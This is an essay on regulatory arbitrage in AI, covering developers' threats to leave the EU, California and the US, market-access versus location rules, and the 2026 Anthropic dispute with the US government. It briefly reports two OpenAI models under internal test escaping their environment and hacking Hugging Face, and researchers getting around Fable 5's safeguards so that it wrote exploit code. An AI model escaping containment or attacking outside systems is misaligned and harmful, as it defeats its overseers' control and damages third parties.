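# Regulatory arbitrage in AI: developers moving to countries with weaker rules

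## When it pays an AI developer to move, and why that weakens national rules

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to carry out an activity so that weaker rules apply. It is possible in AI because rules differ between jurisdictions, which are territories with their own laws and regulators, such as countries, US states or the European Union. A government that regulates AI strictly therefore has to consider that developers may leave, or say they might. Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has warned the European Union and California about their AI laws, and a dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the US government has raised the question of whether such a company could leave the United States.

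The practice is older than today's AI industry. Google scanned the books for Google Books, its searchable library, in the United States, where it could plead fair use against copyright claims. EU copyright law covers only acts inside the EU, so Google arguably escaped liability there for the copying, even though Europeans could use the service. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), treat the episode as arbitrage over the place of product development. Google could do this by choosing where to carry out one step of the work, without moving its headquarters or giving up its European users.

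### What a developer can move

An AI developer can split itself up in the same way. It can change its legal seat, the country under whose law the parent company exists, and leave almost everything else in place. Even that costs money; Langdock spent millions on moving its legal headquarters to Germany, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). Langdock moved into the EU, with its comparatively strict AI law, because it wants to become a "European hyperscaler", so companies evidently look for more than light regulation in a seat. Staff are harder to move because they have homes and visas and can resign.

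Developers also need compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. Shipping a data centre's worth of chips abroad is a large undertaking, but a developer that rents its training compute can rent it in another country. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats companies "simply moving their workloads" as a separate risk from companies relocating their business. Model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are the easiest to move. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes carrying models across borders as trivial. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the servers that answer users can be anywhere with power and a good connection.

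What a developer would move depends on what the rule applies to. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues think it is unclear whether that copyright law applies to training outside the EU, and they see an incentive for developers to train elsewhere.

### How a national rule loses its force

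The simplest way for a developer to undercut a country's rules is to move abroad and keep selling there. Lancieri and colleagues include this in their definition of evasion, in which a company moves an activity to a place with lighter rules but still hopes to supply customers in the country it left. That country's regulator then finds it harder to inspect the developer, while its citizens keep using the product.

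A model can also cause harm in a country where its developer has no customers, because a fraudster can run it on a foreign server to target people there. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that a British law on frontier AI needs international scope, partly because models and their effects cross borders easily. Strict domestic rules may even push more users to foreign providers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on models whose weights anyone can download, describes a scenario in which governments severely restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, and users turn to offshore providers and informal channels that are harder to audit.

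A rule can also weaken without any developer moving. A government that expects to lose jobs, tax revenue and standing if developers leave may water down a bill before it passes, or never introduce one. Legislators rarely know what a move would cost the company, so they have trouble telling a plan from a bluff, and the company risks little by bluffing. This effect is also hard to study, because when a government drops a clause to keep a developer from leaving, there is no relocation to count.

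A race to the bottom occurs when governments weaken their rules in turn, each to keep or attract firms. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example from before the AI boom. Ireland courted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and gained well-paid jobs and exports. Those gains gave it reason to cater to the companies further, while other EU countries bore the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

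Fear of falling behind a rival country can put similar pressure on legislators, even when no company threatens to leave. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri argues that the fear is misplaced because clear rules reduce uncertainty and investment flows towards regulated markets. Abiri also cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is only partly reassuring, since factories are much harder to move than model weights.

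### Location rules and market-access rules

How much a developer gains by moving depends heavily on whom the law covers. A location rule, such as a licence requirement for training runs in the country's data centres, binds developers that work in the territory, so a developer can escape it by moving. A market-access rule binds anyone who offers a product in the territory, wherever they made it, so a developer that moves but still sells to customers there remains bound.

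Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that buyers would not leave the EU to avoid the draft AI Act, just as people do not emigrate because restaurant meals cost more at home. Buyers could have switched to unregulated foreign products at practically no cost if the law had left out imports, but the draft covered imports. They expected that research would probably leave, however, if the EU regulated research and development directly, before any product reached the market.

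Governments tend to start with rules about conduct on their own soil, which are cheaper to enforce, and some broaden them when companies evade them. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever it is stored. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some commentators read provisions of the AI Act as an attempt to prevent the same kind of evasion. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare even among digital firms, partly because firms can anticipate such countermeasures.

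To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year in profit before the cost of the rule, including $1.5 billion in the regulating country. Moving out would have a one-time cost of $2 billion. The rule's cost falls on the whole business, for example by delaying every new model the developer trains, and complying once satisfies every country that has the same rule.

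| Rule and its yearly cost | Yearly profit if the developer complies | What escape requires | Yearly profit after escape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location rule, $50 million | $4.95 billion | Moving | $5 billion | Moving takes 40 years to pay off |
| Location rule, $4 billion | $1 billion | Moving | $5 billion | Moving pays off in half a year |
| Market-access rule, $50 million | $4.95 billion | Moving and giving up the country's customers | $3.5 billion | The developer complies |
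| Market-access rule, $4 billion | $1 billion | Moving and giving up the country's customers | $3.5 billion | The developer leaves the market |
| The same $4 billion rule in markets worth $4.5 billion of profit | $1 billion | Moving and giving up all those markets | $0.5 billion | The developer complies |

Moving to save $50 million a year is an even worse deal than the forty-year payback suggests. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that saving is worth only $1 billion today, half the cost of the move, even if it lasts forever. A developer that threatens to leave over a rule that costs it so little is probably bluffing or has some other reason to go.

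Under the market-access rule, the developer saves nothing by moving unless it also gives up the $1.5 billion it earns from the country's customers. It would do that to escape a $4 billion burden. The burden a country can impose before the developer leaves is therefore limited to roughly what its market is worth to the developer, and the limit is lower for a small country than for a large one. The last row shows that the limit rises if enough other markets adopt the same rule, because the developer then has too little left to sell to. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, relies on the same logic in its proposal to certify countries' AI rules and restrict imports from uncertified countries.

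The $2 billion is the weakest number in the example, because it applies only if the developer must move what it already has. Siegmann and Anderljung suspected that compliance costs would more often affect where manufacturers build new plants than lead them to move existing ones. This may be even more true of AI. According to figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. This suggests that much of the hardware a developer will use in a few years has not been built yet. Building the next data centre in another country costs far less than moving an existing one, and the developer does not have to announce that it is leaving.

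### Who can actually leave

The same figures show why a frontier developer is hard to move. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that 50 to 67 per cent of what it spends on developing a model goes on chips, and another 25 to 50 per cent on paying researchers. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a company seeking full independence from its old government would have to take its chips and researchers with it, along with its money and intellectual property, and that the US government could probably stop it. Such a company also has paying customers in the countries that might regulate it, so a market-access rule gives regulators leverage over it.

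A small firm that hosts a model for misuse has none of these ties. In *Offshore*, an essay for the national-security site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) imagines a firm that wants to generate disinformation using a text model with no safeguards and sell it to a political party to swing an election in a neighbouring country. The firm's home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from a firm in Ireland, on data bought in a country with weak privacy law, in a data centre leased in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Each part of the operation is in a country whose law suits it, and an investigator would need help from all of those governments to build a case.

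Nussbaum takes the pattern from money laundering and from shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules while running the ships from somewhere else. Nussbaum argues that software will be even harder to tie to one country's rules, since cargo ships are easy to track. The same thing happens within the US, where Delaware attracts incorporations and South Dakota attracts trusts. In 2023 the most effective models belonged to large firms with much to lose, and Nussbaum expected smaller and less constrained organisations to get hold of them as they became cheaper to run. The election scheme is hypothetical, but it shows a limit of market-access rules, because a firm like this has no lawful business in the victim's country to lose. In the terms of the worked example, moving costs the firm almost nothing and the market at stake is worth zero.

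### Token sales after July 2017

Sales of crypto tokens provide useful evidence of an industry moving, because the sellers had so little to relocate. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens online to buyers around the world. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment markets, reported that the tokens sold by one such venture, the DAO, were securities. Its reasoning could apply to many other offerings, and enforcement actions followed.

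Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted the offerings in eight world regions each month from January 2014 to December 2021. Their model estimates how far Europe diverged from the other regions after the report, controlling for each region's baseline and for the worldwide boom and bust. Europe gained about 13.9 offerings a month relative to the others, from an average of 2.6 a month beforehand, though the estimate is imprecise (the standard error is 6.6). Without Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Malta and the other crypto hubs, the gain falls to 5.7 a month.

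The raw counts make the shift look smaller. Europe's share of the offerings rose from 43 per cent (109 of 254) before the report to 50 per cent afterwards. If Europe had grown at the same rate as the rest of the world, it would have reached about 14 offerings a month. It reached nearly 19, which leaves four or five a month unexplained by general growth. However, Sharma and colleagues report that the effect also holds in versions of the model that compare proportional growth.

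The North American result is a bigger problem for the idea that sellers fled US enforcement. As a check, Sharma and colleagues reran the comparison with each of the other regions in place of Europe, and North America came out slightly ahead, by about 1.3 offerings a month. If sellers had fled, we would expect North America to fall relative to other regions. The data also place each seller by its registered legal entity where that is known, so some of Europe's gain may be little more than a change of legal seat. Sharma and colleagues explicitly draw no strong causal conclusion. Without better data I can only guess, but the pattern fits new ventures setting up in Europe at least as well as it fits existing ones leaving America.

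### When different rules are useful

Differences between countries' rules can also be useful, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. When jurisdictions try different rules, others can compare the results, whereas a mistake in a single worldwide rule would apply everywhere. Countries' approaches already vary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that South Korea has a framework law, Japan and Singapore rely on voluntary tools, and Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile are drafting broad bills with binding duties.

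Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes of the contest between governments and companies. Several local regimes can coexist, with countries tolerating some evasion to avoid a tit-for-tat conflict. Countries can agree to harmonise their rules. One large jurisdiction can set the standard for everyone because companies find it cheaper to sell a single product, which is known as the Brussels effect. For example, Apple put USB-C sockets on its iPhones worldwide after the EU required them. Finally, countries can insist on their own rules whatever the consequences, and the market splits up.

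In a shorter account for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold call the coexistence of local regimes "benign fragmentation" and say it can work well when compliance is cheap and economies of scale matter little. Economies of scale matter a lot in frontier AI because training runs are expensive. For AI, the three expect a fragmented world with occasional bursts of cooperation. The argument that separate regimes let places experiment with rules also assumes that a failed experiment hurts mainly the place that ran it. That is a reasonable assumption for rules on chatbot disclosures, for example, but not for rules on a model that someone in one country can use to attack people in another.

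Variety in national rules also burdens small companies more than large ones, as United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) observes, because a multinational can pay lawyers to follow dozens of regimes and a start-up often cannot. The variety may not come from countries experimenting freely, either. In the jurisdictions surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, places with more developed AI industries tend to choose voluntary approaches, while some of the most demanding bills come from countries with less industry to lose. The survey does not establish the cause of this pattern, which could be fear that developers will leave, successful lobbying, or an honest belief that light rules suit a growing industry.

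## OpenAI's warnings to the European Union and California

OpenAI has warned two governments that strict AI rules could drive AI companies away. It talked about withdrawing its products from Europe, which would have meant giving up its customers there. In California, it predicted that developers would leave the state, presumably while still selling to residents.

### Europe, May 2023

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured Europe in May 2023. The draft set extra safety requirements for "high-risk" systems and might have classed large models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. In London on 24 May, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*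 (Perrigo, 2023) also quoted him as saying that the law was "not inherently flawed" but there were "technical limits to what's possible".

Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied in a tweet the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. He pointed companies to a voluntary pact that would cover the period until the law was ready. On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn.

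Altman's original remark partly described the law. If a company cannot technically meet a requirement, its only lawful option is to withdraw, however much the market is worth. But the draft was still open to change, as Altman knew. He told Reuters that week that the draft would be "overregulating" and that he had heard it would "get pulled back".

The final Act gives general-purpose models their own set of duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that even the riskiest of these models are held to a much lower standard than high-risk systems. OpenAI therefore got something close to what it wanted, although the sequence of events does not show that its threat to leave influenced the outcome.

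### California, August 2024

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to test their largest models for safety. By August 2024 it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, have an outside audit every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

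According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an earlier, stricter version of the bill required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify their answer to a new state office under penalty of perjury. It also directed courts to disregard a company's corporate structure if the company had unreasonably arranged it to avoid liability. Wiener later removed the new office from the bill and replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one.

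OpenAI opposed the amended bill in a letter that August, arguing that Congress should regulate AI and suggesting that companies would leave California to avoid the bill's requirements. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to companies that offered services to Californians from elsewhere. On that reading, SB 1047 regulated access to California's market, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving to Texas. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms.

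### The Encina study

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concluded that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industries to shut down or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition against the bill, publicised the finding in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

The study is six slides long and mostly compiles published figures on how much AI business California has. For example, 32 of the 50 companies on a Forbes list of promising private AI firms were Californian, and Bay Area start-ups received 52.6 per cent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2023. To show how much tax was at stake, Encina Advisors calculated that the 111,259 Californian workers in the official industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. But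 that category covers research and development across most of the physical, engineering and life sciences, so it includes many workers who have nothing to do with AI.

Encina surveyed no companies and did not estimate how many would leave. It called the potential loss "difficult" to quantify. Much of its reading of the bill comes from a Q&A published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047. The slides also wrongly describe a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 per cent, when it is about 132 per cent. CalChamber repeated the wrong figure.

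The more serious problem is that Encina never asked what a company would gain by moving. It suggested that other US states would be attractive because they already have technology clusters and moving there costs less than moving abroad. That is plausible, but Encina did not consider whether a company in Austin with customers in Los Angeles would still have to comply with California's rules. The slides roughly estimate what California would lose if its AI companies left, but give very little reason to think they would leave.

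*The California Approach*, published by the Texas think tank TPPF, said that states like Texas would welcome companies driven out by the bill "with open arms".

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One objection in his veto message, which The Verge Today reproduced, was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. We do not know how much the talk of departures influenced him.

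### Whom the laws cover

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These definitions do not depend on where the developer is based, though California would find it harder to enforce the law against a company with no business in the state.

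SB 53 is mainly about transparency. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Anthropic backed the bill and OpenAI did not endorse it, Fortune (2025) reported. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across US states, the strictest bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

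The EU's AI Act also covers companies based elsewhere. Under Article 2, it applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and to foreign providers and users of AI systems when the output is used in the EU. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the rule on output is meant to prevent circumvention. Without it, a European company could, for example, avoid the Act by sending its data to a contractor abroad, having an AI system process it there, and importing only the results.

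Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could fine providers from August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market by August 2025 into compliance. All providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and most must also document their models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. An American developer that released a new model in the EU in December 2026 would have to follow these rules and could be fined for breaking them.

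Complying with the Act appears to cost little compared with the value of the European market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites compliance cost estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, while the Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. A frontier developer's compliance costs could be much higher than these estimates, especially if the rules delay a release.

### How developers can still avoid the rules

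A developer can give up part of a market more easily than all of it. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-handling versions of its Llama 3.2 models from European developers, after blaming the EU's unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU but let them use products that others had built with the models. A market-access rule can therefore deprive a country's developers of a model without keeping out the model's effects. A threat to withhold one product is also much more believable than OpenAI's threat in 2023, because the company would lose much less.

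Market-access rules also do little to constrain models that a company never sells. A developer can use a model internally for months, to write code or help build the next model, without placing it on any market. Such models can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, did not have to leave California to fall outside those rules.

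*Red Teaming AI Policy* catalogues ways companies might follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. The most drastic is to arrange the business so that the Act does not apply. For example, a company could run its AI outside the EU and have a person there read the output before making a decision about someone in Europe. It could then argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. Recital 22 makes this harder, but the company could still dispute whether what Europeans received was the AI's output.

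A company could also label commercial work as research, because the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. The Act relaxes some rules for open-source models too, so a company might publish a model under an open licence while withholding what others need to use it.

Finally, a company that accepts that the Act applies can try to get into a category with lighter duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer might train a large model and then use it to teach a smaller one that performs nearly as well but stays below the threshold. It might also choose benchmarks that make its model look less capable, or present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model because educational AI can count as high-risk.

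Seed producers did something similar when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. They used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, which produced seeds with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. For AI, most of this is still hypothetical. The paper found little documented avoidance of the Act, and the courts had not yet interpreted it.

### California's stricter proposals in 2026

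In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that the law cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

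Two years earlier OpenAI had predicted that companies would leave a state to avoid its safety law. That warning may still have been sincere, since SB 1047 was broader and OpenAI changed its position just after its own models had caused a serious incident. A company that already has to improve its monitoring also has an interest in making competitors do the same. Still, legislators now have a good reason to ask for evidence when a developer says a law will drive it away.

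In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. On 18 November he published the resulting recommendations, which go well beyond SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

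California could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

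These proposals would give developers more reason to move than SB 53 does, because they regulate research and training as well as finished products. A developer could avoid them by training its models in Nevada if the legislature applies them only to work done in California, rather than to every model offered there. A shutdown order would also be harder to enforce against a data centre in Texas.

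*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Newsom wants the plan to become a template for federal law. A federal law would remove the option of moving to another state, which Encina had considered the most attractive.

### Have strict rules driven developers out?

OpenAI stayed in both Europe and California. This is weak evidence that strict rules are harmless, because neither government imposed the rule that OpenAI had warned about. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and California later passed a milder law. The EU gave general-purpose models lighter duties than Altman had feared. In 2025 Newsom also vetoed a bill on companion chatbots for young people after a campaign by the tech industry (*State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit*, Los Angeles Times, 2025).

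Company counts do not settle the matter either. *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (Fan, 2026), a brief for a business group, places 33 of the top 50 private AI companies in California, one more than in Encina's 2024 figures. There was certainly no exodus, but SB 1047 never took effect, so Encina's prediction remains untested. SB 53 had only just come into force when the brief appeared.

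Companies still make this argument. In a 2025 warning quoted by Abiri, OpenAI told the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. That year it also told the British government that investment and talent would go where the rules encourage AI development.

In reply, Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that Europe trails the United States in technology less because of digital regulation than because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. This is a good answer to people who treat Europe's small technology sector as proof that regulation drives companies out. But it is not evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to a rule much stricter than any it has faced.

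Abiri also cites Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that completed the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Some of that difference probably reflects which companies got in and finished, and a sandbox is much friendlier to companies than a shutdown order. Abiri's point about China is more relevant to the threat that developers will leave. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval, so a developer would not easily escape regulation by moving there.

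Surveys of founders could help, but they need questions about AI rules in particular. Abiri cites one by Tech Nation, a British network for technology companies, in which 43 per cent of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. In evidence to Parliament, Tech Nation pointed to shortages of AI talent and of capital for growing companies, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would leave because of an AI safety law.

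## Anthropic and the United States: whether a leading developer can leave

In 2026 Anthropic had a stronger reason to leave its home country than any safety law has yet given a frontier developer. The US government blacklisted it in March and cut off foreign users of its best models in June. The dispute began because the government wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions it had placed on its own product, not because Anthropic was trying to escape safety rules. The dispute is still a good test of how mobile such a company is, because politicians in three European countries invited Anthropic to their countries during it.

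### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates Americans' rights, according to DW's *AI* (2026).

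President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label no US firm had received before, and the Pentagon set a 180-day limit for removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that Hegseth had acted under two laws, so the company had to challenge the label in two courts.

Anthropic won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin suspended one label on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

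Anthropic has so far lost in Washington. The appeals court there refused on 8 April to suspend the second label (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026), and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thought in November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

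### Offers from Germany and Britain

In March Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesperson of Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. He wanted them to offer Anthropic a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, money from European investors including pension funds, and a guarantee that European governments would work with it. Mieves told DW that the plan would probably not succeed. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, called it a "very, very nice idea" but unrealistic. Anthropic's main investors include Amazon and Google, and Abbou feared that a move would endanger the company's contracts and funding. He preferred a joint AI lab in Europe.

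AI News (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people, that British officials had drawn up more modest proposals to put to Amodei when he visited in late May. They wanted Anthropic to expand its London office and take a second stock listing on the London Stock Exchange. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain. Accepting both proposals would have left it fully within the US government's reach, because its parent company and its American data centres would have stayed where they were.

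### The June order and the stock listing

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

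The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, prompt warnings about misuse, and staff and compute for joint testing.

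The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users around the world got Fable 5 back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Noqta (2026), a small technology site.

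While the order was still in force, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He did not explain how this could happen and expected scepticism, according to *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (Reuters, 28 June). *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that he could have meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or something looser.

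Anthropic's staff, meanwhile, had gone to Washington to negotiate. Semafor reported that the company's planned stock market listing added to the pressure on it, because shares are hard to sell when one of a company's key products is unavailable. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq in October, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal seat as Delaware and its head office as San Francisco. The company priced the shares on 18 November, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

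After months of conflict with its government, Anthropic tied itself more closely to American investors. It may never have wanted to leave, so this does not prove that it was unable to. DW and Reuters asked the company about the invitations but had received no answer when they published.

### How the US government could stop a departure

Anders Woodruff had considered the question in a February essay for Redwood Research. He imagines a company that wants to escape the US government's control altogether. Renting servers abroad from an American cloud provider would not be enough, because the government could give orders to the provider.

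Chips are the most obvious obstacle. US export controls forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without permission. The list includes AI chips, and the president can change it. A company can break these rules without selling anything, because shipping its own chips to its own data centre abroad counts as an export.

If the company left its chips behind, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign person or country has an interest, if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company can hardly move abroad without dealing with foreigners, so the government could stop it from transferring money, equipment or model weights. Woodruff expects courts to read the threat condition broadly, and thinks a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs matters little here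 because tariffs are taxes, not outright bans. The government could use export controls or the emergency law without a new vote in Congress, and executives who defied them could go to prison.

A frontier developer could not leave secretly either. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would need to know about the plan. Any cloud provider, bank or shipping firm that helped would also be breaking the law, so the company would have to do almost everything alone.

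The company could abandon its American assets and start again, but Woodruff thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it were already far ahead of everyone else. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, although he found no good figures for where each developer's compute is. The government could also keep the company from buying new chips by threatening to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software. The company would lose access to US investors and to any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in America, so even paying salaries would be hard. Its researchers could use what they remembered, but that probably wouldn't be enough for it to catch up with the companies that stayed.

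Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. A company that wanted to take leased chips abroad would need the owner's consent as well as the government's.

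### What remains of the threat to leave

A threat to leave works only if the government believes the company could go. Woodruff concludes that frontier developers cannot gain leverage by threatening to relocate, because the president could block the move with an order. This is a strong reply to a developer that threatens to leave over a federal safety law, as long as the president would rather keep the company.

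Woodruff's argument does not help a US state. California cannot stop a company from moving to Texas, so the argument does not answer the warning OpenAI gave the state in 2024. A company that cannot leave can still argue that strict rules will help its foreign competitors. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that tighter regulation in the West could let rivals in less-regulated regions innovate and grow faster.

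### How well the argument holds up

The June order supports Woodruff's argument, and in one respect it went further than he expected. He thought the government would use export controls on chips and emergency powers on model weights, but it applied export controls directly to two models, with immediate effect. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Because it covered foreign employees, British staff at a bigger London office would have lost access to the company's best models.

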